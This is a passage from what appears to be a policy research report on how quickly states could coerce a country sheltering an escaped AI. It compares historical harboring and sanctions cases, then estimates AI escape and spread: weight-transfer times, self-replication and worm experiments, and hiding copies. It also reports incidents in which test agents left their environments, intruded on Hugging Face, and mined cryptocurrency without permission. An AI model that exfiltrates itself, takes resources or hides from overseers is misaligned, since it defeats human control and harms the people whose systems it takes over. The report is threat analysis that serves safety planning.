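| Sudan | June 26, 1995: attempt to kill Egypt's president | January 31, 1996: UN demand | UN sanctions from May 10, 1996 | May 1996: Osama bin Laden left for Afghanistan | 11 months | Under 4 months |
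| Syria | August 1984: first major attacks by the Kurdistan Workers' Party | September 16, 1998: Turkish threat | Turkish troops near the border | October 9, 1998: Abdullah Öcalan left | 14 years | 23 days |
| Afghanistan under the Taliban | August 7, 1998: bombing of two American embassies | October 15, 1999: UN demand for bin Laden | UN sanctions from November 14, 1999; American bombing from October 7, 2001 | Refusal; the Taliban lost Kabul on November 13, 2001 | 3 years 3 months | 2 years 1 month |
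| Pakistan | April 22, 2025: Pahalgam attack | April 23, 2025: Indian demand | Treaty suspended at once; Indian strikes on May 7 | No handover | 15 days to the strikes | 14 days to the strikes |

### Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killed 270 people. Investigators took almost three years to build a case. An exhibit list from the International Court of Justice dates the Scottish charges against two Libyans to November 13, 1991. Two weeks later, the United States and Britain demanded that Libya surrender the men, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and renounce terrorism.

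The UN Security Council backed these demands in January 1992. *Security Council resolution 748* (1992), adopted on March 31, noted that Libya had still not fully responded. Its sanctions, which began on April 15, banned flights to and from Libya and the sale of arms and aircraft parts. The Council added a freeze on Libyan funds abroad in November 1993. Libya handed over the suspects more than five years after that.

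| Stage | Dates | Length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and attribution | December 21, 1988 to November 13, 1991 | 2 years 11 months | 28% |
| Demand and authorization | November 13, 1991 to April 15, 1992 | 5 months | 4% |
| Sanctions without agreed terms | April 15, 1992 to August 24, 1998 | 6 years 4 months | 62% |
| Arranging the handover | August 24, 1998 to April 5, 1999 | 7 months | 6% |

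For most of the decade, sanctions were in force and the two sides could not agree on where to hold a trial. The Security Council accounted for very little of the time. *Who “Won” Libya?*, by Jentleson and Whytock, recounts that Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, proposed a trial in a neutral country in March 1992, before the sanctions began. The United States and Britain did not accept it until August 1998, when they offered a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands.

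Nobody can know whether Qaddafi would have honored the early offer. The Middle East Forum's *The Lockerbie Endgame* gives two reasons to doubt it. Extradition might have upset the tribal balance that the regime rested on, and Qaddafi suspected that the West wanted to use the dispute to remove him from power. But Washington did not try to find out. Libya made two secret approaches in early 1992, one through the former senator Gary Hart. The State Department told Hart that there would be no discussions until Libya turned over the bombers.

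The victims' families also pressed Congress and the White House not to compromise, so the people who cared most about the case helped to prolong it. This complicates the argument that coercing states will move faster when they care more, because strong feeling can lead a state to make threats sooner but also delay a settlement. A government that had lost citizens to a rogue AI might find it just as hard to accept anything less than full surrender from the host.

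Both sides had weakened by 1998. Libya's economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993 and barely grew for the rest of the period, inflation reached 50 percent, and Qaddafi faced a coup attempt and an Islamist insurgency. The sanctions were losing support. The Organization of African Unity and the Arab League wanted them lifted, and South African President Nelson Mandela called for a compromise. Hurd (2005) argues in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* that defections forced the United States and Britain to choose between defending the sanctions and defending the credibility of the Security Council, and that they chose the Council.

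The handover took seven months after the two sides agreed on the principle. Kofi Annan's *Letter dated 5 April 1999 from the Secretary-General* describes legal talks in October and November 1998, a visit to Qaddafi on December 5, and help from South Africa and Saudi Arabia in settling Libya's political concerns. According to Jentleson and Whytock, the main concern was whether the trial would be used to undermine the regime. Annan and Mandela had to assure Qaddafi that it would not.

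In July 1995, while under pressure, Libya decided to revive its nuclear program, and it later obtained 20 complete centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, from the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. It gave the program up in December 2003, so the delay did no lasting harm in this case. But Libya used some of its seven years under sanctions to acquire the means of resisting the next demand, which is roughly what entrenchment would mean for a state with an AI.

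### Sudan and bin Laden

Gunmen tried to kill President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt in the Ethiopian capital on June 26, 1995. Ethiopia traced the plot to Sudan and named three suspects it believed had taken refuge there. In September, the Organization of African Unity asked Sudan to hand them over. The Security Council made the same demand on January 31, 1996, and also told Sudan to stop sheltering terrorists. On April 26, it ordered states to reduce the staff of Sudanese embassies and restrict travel by Sudanese officials, starting May 10.

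Attribution and the regional demand took less than three months in Sudan's case, compared with almost three years in Libya's. The first sanctions, which were mild, came seven and a half months after the regional demand. By then, nobody had threatened war or cut off Sudan's trade.

Sudan never delivered the three suspects the Council had asked for, claiming it could not find them. But it was also sheltering Osama bin Laden, who had lived there since about 1991, and the pressure did lead to his departure. The United States had separately urged Sudan to expel him, but did not ask for custody because American prosecutors had not yet charged him with anything. He flew to Afghanistan in the second half of May 1996.

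Measured from the Council's demand, bin Laden's departure from Sudan was one of the faster cases, but it had the worst outcome. Sudan was told to make him leave, and he did, but his organization went on to bomb two American embassies in 1998 and carry out the attacks of September 11, 2001 from Afghanistan, under the Taliban's protection. A similar demand on a state sheltering an AI would be even worse, because the host could send a copy of the weights abroad, announce that the AI had gone, and keep the original, whereas Sudan no longer had bin Laden once he left.

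### Syria and Öcalan

Turkey waited much longer than Ethiopia and then moved much faster. Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), had lived in Syria for about five years when the group began its war against the Turkish state in 1984. Turkish officials knew he was there, although Syria denied it. In 1987 Syria promised to restrain the PKK, in a bargain linked to the Euphrates water that Turkey let through, but Öcalan stayed.

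On September 16, 1998, the commander of Turkey's land forces warned in a speech near the Syrian border that Turkey was running out of patience. President Süleyman Demirel repeated the warning in parliament on October 1. Turkish forces gathered near the border while Egypt and Iran mediated. Öcalan left Syria on October 9. On October 20, in an agreement signed in Adana, Turkey, Syria recognized the PKK as a terrorist organization and promised not to let him return.

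The stages from threat to compliance took 23 days. Conditions favored Turkey, which had a much stronger army next door and did not need the Security Council or a coalition. Syria had lost its Soviet protector, and its president could meet the narrow demand with a single order. Most of the delay in the preceding 14 years came from Turkey's reluctance to make such a large threat, not from any need to gather information or make preparations.

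Öcalan's expulsion turned out differently from the Sudanese case because he could not find another willing host. He tried Russia, Italy and Greece, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya in February 1999, about four months after he left Syria.

### India's strikes on Pakistan

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India blamed Pakistan and suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the waters of the Indus. It said the suspension would last until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied any involvement and called for a neutral investigation. On May 7 India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. The two countries fought for four days and stopped on May 10.

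India attributed the attack quickly because it had to satisfy only itself and did not wait for an outside inquiry, the Security Council or allies. It had responded at a similar pace before, crossing the Line of Control in Kashmir 11 days after an attack in 2016 and bombing a site inside Pakistan 12 days after another in 2019. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not prevent any of these operations, so a nuclear-armed host is not automatically safe from a limited strike.

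The strikes also settled little. India used force quickly three times in nine years, each time in response to a new attack. The United States had a similar experience with Libya. American aircraft bombed Tripoli and Benghazi on April 15, 1986, ten days after a bomb in a Berlin discotheque killed two American soldiers. Jentleson and Whytock find no sign that the raid changed Qaddafi's policy much. Libya responded with more terrorism, and Pan Am flight 103 exploded less than three years later.

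However, these cases may understate what a strike could do to an AI with no copies outside one known building, because bombing a camp leaves the rest of the movement in place.

### What the large studies count

Five cases cannot show how often hosts comply, especially when all five are famous. Larger studies have tried to measure how often pressure works in general, but they define pressure and success differently.

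Robert Art and Patrick Cronin pooled the case studies from their book on American coercive diplomacy in the 1990s and early 2000s with those of George and Simons. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected every episode he could find in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats against terrorist groups and threats made during a war. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott assembled the standard early dataset on economic sanctions and scored each case on its result and on how far sanctions had contributed to it. Robert Pape later re-examined each case they had scored as a success. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*, built the TIES dataset, which includes sanctions that a government threatened but never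 imposed.

| Study | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Art and Cronin | American coercive diplomacy, two sets of case studies | 32% |
| Sechser | 210 military threats, 1918–2001 | 41%, counting only full compliance |
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 uses of sanctions up to 1990 | 34% |
| Pape | The same 115 | Under 5% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threatened or imposed sanctions, 1945–2005 | 27%, or 41% if negotiated settlements count |

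Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes that Hufbauer and colleagues had claimed. He argued that force had directly or indirectly settled 18 of the others, and in another eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether sanctions or force made the target concede, which would matter less to a state trying to stop an AI.

The 32 percent figure comes from a small number of cases, some hard to classify. Norton (2004), reviewing *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, cites Haiti in 1994, where General Raoul Cédras agreed to give up power only after confirming that an American invasion force was on its way. That could be called a last-minute success for coercion or a very short war. Norton also reports Art's caution that leaders sometimes issue threats to convince their own public that they have tried everything before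 going to war. Such threats count as failures even though nobody expected them to work.

A coalition's power may make its threats less likely to succeed. In Sechser's data, threats from states that outspent their targets on arms succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for threats from other states. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in only six of 33 attempts against states without them. Sechser suggests that giving in to a strong challenger is riskier because the challenger can come back with more demands. Qaddafi feared this, and a small host facing the United States or China over an AI might fear it too.

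Targets complied in half the cases where the challenger moved troops or held conspicuous maneuvers after making its threat, compared with one in eight where it did not. As with ultimatums, part of the difference may be that the governments that did so already meant to fight, but the pattern fits the Turkish case. Sechser also found that explicit deadlines are rare, since leaders prefer to keep their options open.

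### The selection effect

Most early research on sanctions looked only at sanctions that governments had imposed. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, explain why this can mislead. A target that expects sanctions to hurt, and does not care enough about the dispute to endure them, will give way when threatened. Because no sanctions are imposed, these studies miss that success, and the targets they do count are unusually stubborn.

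Suppose other states threaten 100 hosts with sanctions and 30 comply at once. The states then sanction the other 70, and ten of those eventually comply. Pressure has worked in 40 of 100 cases, but a researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find ten successes in 70, or 14 percent.

Early successes are indeed common in the TIES data. Of the 576 cases that ended in compliance or a negotiated settlement, 262 did so at the threat stage. But including cases that ended at that stage raises the overall success rate less than the theory might suggest, from 37 percent (314 of 845 imposed sanctions) to 41 percent. The choice of definition has a larger effect, with the rate in the same dataset ranging from 27 to 56 percent depending on whether one includes settlements and how one treats cases with an unknown outcome.

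People are also more likely to remember slow crises. Morgan and colleagues point out that early scholars studied prominent cases, which were prominent because they had dragged on without success. Libya is on every list for that reason. The lists would miss a host that quietly expelled somebody after one phone call, so the cases in the first table probably make coercion look slower than it usually is.

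The stubborn cases may be the right comparison for a sheltered AI, even though they exaggerate how hard coercion is in general. Easily frightened governments would probably not take in an escaped AI, or would switch it off at the first complaint. A crisis would begin only if the host had already considered how others would react and decided to keep the AI anyway.

### How long sanctions last

The average sanctions case in the TIES dataset lasted 2.43 years. Almost half ended within a year, and three-quarters within 2.7 years. In the older dataset by Hufbauer and colleagues, which concentrates on high-profile disputes, the average is 6.4 years.

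Neither figure measures how long a target takes to comply. A case in TIES also ends when the government that made the threat gives up, and if that government never mentions the threat again, the coders close the case after exactly one year. Nearly half of the cases are trade disputes, where less is at stake than with a dangerous AI. The average is also too short because it leaves out cases that were still ongoing, which have no end date.

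The same problem affects newer data. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Among sanctions that have ended, those begun in the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, and those begun in the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. Governments may now lift sanctions sooner, but the recent average is also lower because the longest sanctions from the 2010s have not had time to end. The paper also cites evidence that targets are less likely to comply when the aim concerns terrorism, the category closest to harboring. Financial and military sanctions bring compliance more often than trade sanctions do.

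Even on the most favorable reading of these figures, a coalition relying on ordinary sanctions should expect to wait months, and quite possibly years.

### Two fast responses

The harboring cases do not show how quickly governments can act when they badly want to, because most of the coercing states were not in a hurry. Invasions are a better test of speed because they alarm other governments at once and it is clear who is responsible.

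Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The Security Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed a near-total trade embargo four days later. It authorized force only on November 29, 119 days after the invasion, and gave Iraq until January 15, 1991, to leave. The air war began on January 17, and Iraqi troops held Kuwait until the end of February.

George and Simons note that the Bush administration turned to coercive diplomacy because it lacked political support or military readiness for a war when the crisis began. The United States had to move hundreds of thousands of troops and their equipment to Saudi Arabia, and it announced a second large wave of reinforcements only in November. A vote sooner than 119 days into the crisis might not have brought an earlier ground war, because the troops would have needed the time anyway. Diplomats used that time to assemble a coalition.

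Burgess (2007), in *Playing Poker with a Committee*, examined whether coalitions are bad at coercive diplomacy, using Kuwait and three episodes from the war in Bosnia. He found that the partners disagreed about how much force to use, who should supply it and whether to issue ultimatums. But pressure for action grew over time, and a powerful member eventually took the lead, persuaded the doubters and carried most of the burden. This is moderately good news for a coalition facing a state that shelters an AI, but the process can be slow, and in Bosnia it took more than three years of war.

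Governments moved even faster to freeze Russia's central bank reserves. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Two days later, the United States, the European Commission, Britain, Canada and several other governments announced that they would stop the central bank from using its reserves. The main measures were in force by February 28 and immobilized roughly $300 billion, about half of what Russia held.

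Governments acted quickly for several reasons besides alarm. American intelligence agencies had been warning of an invasion for months, so officials had already been discussing sanctions. The governments that wanted to freeze the money had legal control over the accounts holding it, so they didn't have to send anyone abroad or get Russia's cooperation. They also didn't need approval from the Security Council, where Russia had a veto and used it on February 25.

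Neither the 1990 embargo on Iraq nor the 2022 sanctions on Russia made the invader leave, though both were imposed quickly. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, economists in 1990 tended to think that the embargo would force Iraq out of Kuwait within a year, while many political scientists doubted that sanctions could work against a leader with so much at stake. War began before either prediction could be tested. By 2022, experts agreed almost unanimously that sanctions would do serious economic damage but would not get Russia to leave Ukraine, and the war went on for years.

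### Delays that strong will did not remove

Most of the delay in the harboring cases came from governments' lack of will to act. Turkey tolerated the sheltering of Öcalan for 14 years, then forced him out in about three weeks once it threatened war. The United States and Britain rejected for more than six years a type of trial that they later proposed themselves. Governments that feared for their own survival could avoid many of those years, as the optimistic view assumes. Other delays persisted even when governments were determined, and these set a minimum time for any response.

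Proof can take a long time even when the stakes are high. The Lockerbie investigators were looking into 270 deaths with the full support of two governments, and they still needed almost three years. The fast responses to invasions skipped this stage. India shortened it by acting on its own judgment, but other states might not have joined in on that basis. An AI's actions would leave different evidence from a bomb, so the comparison is loose, but a coalition would still have to convince governments that might prefer not to believe it.

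Moving forces takes days or months, depending on the mission. The Indian strikes, the raid on Libya, and the American strikes of 1998 and 2001 began 10 to 26 days after the attacks that prompted them. American missiles hit Afghanistan and Sudan 13 days after the 1998 embassy bombings. The bombing of Afghanistan began 26 days after September 11, although Congress had authorized force within a week. An invasion takes much longer, as it did in Kuwait.

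Coercion also involves deliberate waiting, because a threat can persuade a host only if the host has time to comply before the punishment begins. The Security Council gave Libya and Sudan about two weeks each before their sanctions took effect, and it gave Iraq 47 days to comply. A coalition facing an AI could set a deadline of hours, but the host's leaders would still have to meet, decide whether the threat was real and perhaps overcome opposition from their own army. If they doubted they could comply in time, they would have less reason to try.

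Economic damage builds slowly. A freeze can be complete within days while shops are still full and soldiers still paid. Libya lost 30 percent of its output in the year after the UN sanctions began, when oil prices and mismanagement were also hurting it, and Qaddafi held out for another six years. Sanctions that cut an AI off from what it directly needs might work sooner, but ordinary sanctions put pressure on a government through its economy and the people who can influence it.

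The last source of delay in Libya was carrying out the agreement, and much of that delay came from having to invent the procedure. Britain and the Netherlands signed a treaty and passed laws so that a Scottish court could sit on Dutch soil, and lawyers spent two months settling questions about how it would work. Suspending the sanctions was much faster because the Security Council had decided in August 1998 exactly what would trigger the suspension. The aircraft carrying the suspects landed in the Netherlands at 9:45 a.m. New York time on April 5, 1999. The suspension took effect at 2 p.m. that day, according to the United Nations' *Measures Against Libya Suspended on 5 April* (1999).

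## How fast an AI could copy itself and gain computing power

Turkey took 23 days to force Öcalan out of Syria, and most other coercing states took far longer. An AI could copy its weights in minutes or hours, but the number of copies it could run would depend on how many accelerators were available. Getting more accelerators, and the money and electricity to run them, would probably take much longer than copying the weights, and researchers have tested this ability the least.

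### How long it takes to send the weights

Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, about the size of the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download. A state might shelter a larger or smaller model. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a fast data-center connection carrying 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second would transfer the weights in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. An ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours.

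| Size of the weights | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 119 gigabytes | 95 seconds | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| 10 terabytes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 9 days 6 hours |

These times assume that nothing else is using the connection, so real transfers would take somewhat longer. But even the slowest transfer in the table takes less than half the time Turkey needed. Somebody could also carry a terabyte across a border on a pocket-sized drive. Within a day or two of the AI's arrival, other states would therefore have to assume that a copy might exist outside the host country. That copy could do nothing until somebody loaded it onto suitable hardware.

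### How many copies could run

A model has to fit into the memory of the accelerators that run it. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes, 16 of them hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for one terabyte of weights and some working memory. On these assumptions, a data center with 10,000 accelerators could run 10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 copies. The same data center could run 10,000 copies of a model small enough to fit on one accelerator, or about 60 copies of the ten-terabyte model from the 2024 debate.

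The AI could fill such a data center in an afternoon. Suppose each running copy sends the weights to one new group of 16 accelerators at 10 gigabits per second, and the new copies then do the same. The number of copies would double about every 13 minutes and pass 625 in the tenth round, after about 2 hours 13 minutes plus the time each copy needs to start up.

Growth then stops, because the next copy would have to take accelerators from an existing one. Doubling times of an hour or less therefore apply only while the AI can reach free hardware.

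### What the copying experiments found

In 2025, researchers still disagreed about whether AI agents could copy themselves. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split the task into 201 smaller ones, such as obtaining resources and copying weights out of a secure system, and found that none of five advanced models could do everything needed. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that more than ten models had succeeded, some small enough for a personal computer, but the researchers had given them access to the target machine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed both teams' work and called the evidence speculative and conflicting. Neither team had shown an AI that kept copying itself without human help while gathering resources and avoiding detection.

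In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested the break-in and the copying together. The researchers told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Release | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
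| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72 percent of its runs.

The increase from 6 to 81 percent took nine months and came from improvement in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it usually failed afterward, when it had to move a very large file and get the model working on an unfamiliar machine. Claude Opus 4.6 moved the file in all but one run. An AI with a host would not need to break in or install itself, because the host's technicians could set up as many copies as the hardware allowed.

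The same researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that needs only one accelerator, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and that one made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers stopped the experiment there, although the last copy could have continued.

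That chain shows how fast copying can go, but not how often it would succeed. Excluding refusals, a larger Qwen model produced a working copy in 19 percent of attempts at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If the steps are independent and each copy gets one attempt, the chance of completing all three is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in 1,000. An agent that could keep trying would be much more likely to succeed, although each failed attempt might alert somebody.

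The targets were easy to attack because each had one simple weakness and none of the defenses a real company would normally have, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. Because the agents were instructed to copy themselves, the tests didn't measure whether they would try to do so without instructions.

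Claude did not copy itself either. Its users have no access to its weights, so the agent installed a Qwen model instead. The 81 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that a leading model could move its own, much larger weights. But a sheltered AI might deliberately install weaker models in other countries to act for it if the host gave in. Shutting down the host's data center would then stop the most capable system but not the weaker models.

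### Harder targets and longer tests

Some of the same Fudan researchers later tested agents against more realistic servers. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 300 targets around 30 real software vulnerabilities. Each server also ran one or three secure programs, so an agent given only the server's network address had to work out which program was vulnerable. The 19 models gained control in 10.7 to 69.3 percent of attempts, and more capable models generally did better.

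So simple targets do not fully explain the high break-in rates in Palisade's tests. But the Fudan agents did not have to copy anything, and every server had a known vulnerability for them to find. Luo and colleagues caution that real networks often have active defenses and decoys, and that a large attack would also have to spread from machine to machine.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. The worm used an open-weight model, running on GPUs it had captured, to plan a different attack for each machine. They released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common vulnerabilities. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent of the network.

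That averages about one new machine every eight hours, compared with one every 54 minutes in Palisade's chain. The worm had to find its own targets among servers, office computers and small internet-connected devices, which probably explains much of the difference. Many of the machines could not run the model, so the copies on them sent their questions to the captured GPUs. These copies gave the worm more places to attack from but no more computing power.

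The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. A stealthier version might survive longer on a defended network but would probably spread more slowly, because it would have to avoid conspicuous activity.

### Why many copies can have little computing power

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI could spread without data centers. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process of spreading in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). In four of five runs, GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model to all eight machines on a test network, and in the other it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. When each generation passed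 troubleshooting notes to the next, the rate of successful installation rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent.

The study also considered cheap household devices, which are often poorly protected. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) among them. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-word answer would take almost an hour.

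The researchers then applied the result to Kimwolf, a real criminal network that had infected more than 2 million devices at its peak. If 15 devices can run one copy, 2 million could run about 133,000. But 华尔街见闻 reports that together, those copies would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 accelerators. A data center with 10,000 H100s would have 250 times as much.

Such a network would also take time to build. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), another Chinese report on the study, gives a doubling time measured in days. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If each took three days, the AI would need about seven weeks, assuming nobody repaired the devices and the AI never ran short of new ones.

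Such a network would be hard to shut down because it would be spread over so many homes, with no central point where somebody could turn it off. By October, Anthropic had not seen any AI copying itself beyond human control. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of copying themselves, but still made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. Anthropic expected them to overcome this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Household devices could therefore help a small AI survive, but they would be a poor replacement for a host's data center for large amounts of work.

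### How long people took to respond to a real intrusion

The experiments measure how fast agents can act. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 also provides dates for the human response. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents doing earlier tasks reach the public internet, and an internal team at OpenAI sees some of this |
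| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert at OpenAI, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes an internal service offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents again gain access to the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents get into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
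| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| July 19 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes the connection public |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family |
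| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

After OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet on July 8, the company took 11 days to notice suspicious activity and one more day to connect the agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face. An AI that took 54 minutes per copy could make about 320 copies one after another in 12 days if it had enough easy targets. The agents did not take their weights with them, but if they had, they might have passed through Gruetzemacher's self-exfiltration window before anyone knew whose they were.

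Investigators had nearly ideal conditions. OpenAI owned the machines the agents ran on and had records of what they had done. Hugging Face cooperated, and the two companies confirmed the connection within a day by comparing evidence. Foreign governments investigating a sheltered AI would have no access to the host's records, and the host might lie to them.

Some of the delay was avoidable. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, earlier signals could have led to a faster response, and it has since planned better monitoring. The intrusion was also the first known case of its kind, so nobody was looking for it. The next investigation might take only hours if the people with the records wanted to find the answer.

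During the shutdown, OpenAI controlled every machine involved and wanted to stop the model, but it needed nine days after July 20 to find the last running version. A host that decides to comply could therefore miss a deadline of a few days without meaning to, and other states might mistake the delay for defiance.

A quieter incident may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own models' cybersecurity tests for cases like OpenAI's and disclosed three on July 30. The search had missed some records in which the model also had internet access. When Anthropic found those in August, it discovered a fourth incident, from January. A company can therefore have complete records of an incident and still not know about it. The seven-month gap doesn't measure how long detection takes when people are looking, because the search came long after the event.

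### Money and accelerators

None of the copying experiments measured how fast an AI could earn money. Many tests include "resource acquisition", but the term can mean as little as logging in and starting a computer, as it does in the Fudan team's comparison of its own tests with those of DeepMind, OpenAI and METR. For ethical reasons, the Fudan team used an imitation of a cloud company's login system on its own network. Passing such a test shows that an AI can use an account, but not that it can pay for one.

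There is a little evidence of AI agents trying to make money on their own. In December 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Mining uses computing power to earn digital money, which leaves an agent less power to run copies of itself. The example shows that an agent may seek income without instructions, but not that it could earn enough to grow.

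Rental prices give an idea of how much money an AI would need to run copies of itself. Palisade puts the price of one A100, an older accelerator that can run the small Qwen model, at $1 to $2 an hour. Two H100s cost $5 to $8 an hour. A small copy costs $24 to $48 a day to run. The one-terabyte model, which needs 16 H100s, costs about $1,000 to $1,500 a day, and 625 copies of it would cost roughly $600,000 to $960,000 a day.

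An AI whose copies earned more than it cost to rent the computers they ran on could keep paying for new copies, as in Segerie's example. But it would depend on the companies renting out those computers, which can check who their customers are and cancel their accounts.

Buying hardware would make the AI more independent, but it is much slower. Suppose each accelerator costs $30,000, including its share of the server. The 16 needed for one copy would then cost $480,000. A copy that had $1,000 a day left after expenses would need 480 days to buy the hardware for a second copy, while one that had $16,000 a day left would need 30 days. The table compares these two cases with a host's help and with the spread to household devices.

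| How the AI gains computing power | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A host gives it an existing data center | 10,000 free accelerators | 625 copies on the first day |
| It buys hardware with a high income | Each copy saves $16,000 a day | 625 copies after about nine months |
| It buys hardware with a modest income | Each copy saves $1,000 a day | 625 copies after about 12 years |
| It spreads to household devices | Copies double every three days | The power of about 40 H100s after seven weeks |

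These are illustrations, not forecasts. The two purchasing cases start with one copy and ignore delivery times and falling prices. They also assume that income per copy stays the same as the number of copies grows, which becomes hard to believe in the high-income case, where 625 copies would earn $10 million a day. The AI might instead steal a large sum at the start, and then income would matter less than finding someone willing to sell it the chips.

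A state's help therefore makes the biggest difference at the beginning. The host can order the transfer of accelerators it already owns, sparing the AI months or years of saving to buy them. Once that stock runs out, the host's advantage shrinks. At the same assumed price, another 10,000 accelerators would cost $300 million, which many governments could afford, but the chipmakers' home governments could block the sale.

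Without a state's help, an AI can grow fastest by stealing computing power. The worm that Guan and colleagues built paid nothing for the machines it captured. However, Palisade notes that only a small but growing share of internet servers have suitable GPUs. Owners are also likely to notice when a valuable accelerator stops doing their work, and they can turn it off.

Outside experts quoted by Live Science raised similar doubts about leading models. Jeff Watkins, an executive at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought a system as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needed too much hardware. That objection is strong for an AI that has to steal everything it uses but much weaker for one whose host has a large data center, at least until the AI tries to establish itself elsewhere.

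### Electricity and secrecy

A single copy needs little power. If 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, each one accounts for 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A copy running on sixteen would draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as 15 to 20 average American homes. An office building could supply that with no visible sign from outside.

Together, the 625 copies would draw about 13 megawatts. At one site, they would need an industrial power supply and a large cooling plant, which satellites can often identify. Dividing them among 625 office buildings would avoid the cooling plant, but the AI would then need people to rent the rooms and to install and repair the machines. Each additional person might tell somebody or make a mistake.

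Transfers between machines can also attract attention. The experts who spoke to Live Science thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. Palisade agrees that copying leaves visible signs, but says AI companies routinely move large models, so one more transfer may look normal. Technicians in a host's data center would expect such transfers. An outsider might see only encrypted traffic leaving the country, and would have to work out whether one terabyte of it was an AI.

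## How fast a host state could come to depend on the AI

A host that could still switch the AI off might refuse to do so for any of four reasons, which would develop at very different speeds. Nobody has observed a host in this position, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

| Reason to refuse | How soon it could arise | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is useful | Days | Military planners who already use AI |
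| Essential systems rely on it | Several months to two years | The Pentagon's use of Claude; Chinese models in American companies |
| Officials have a personal stake in it | The day they approve the shelter | Past hosts, such as Libya |
| It can punish removal | Days to weeks, if it has network access | Hacking and copying experiments, none of which involved a host |

### Reasons that could arise quickly

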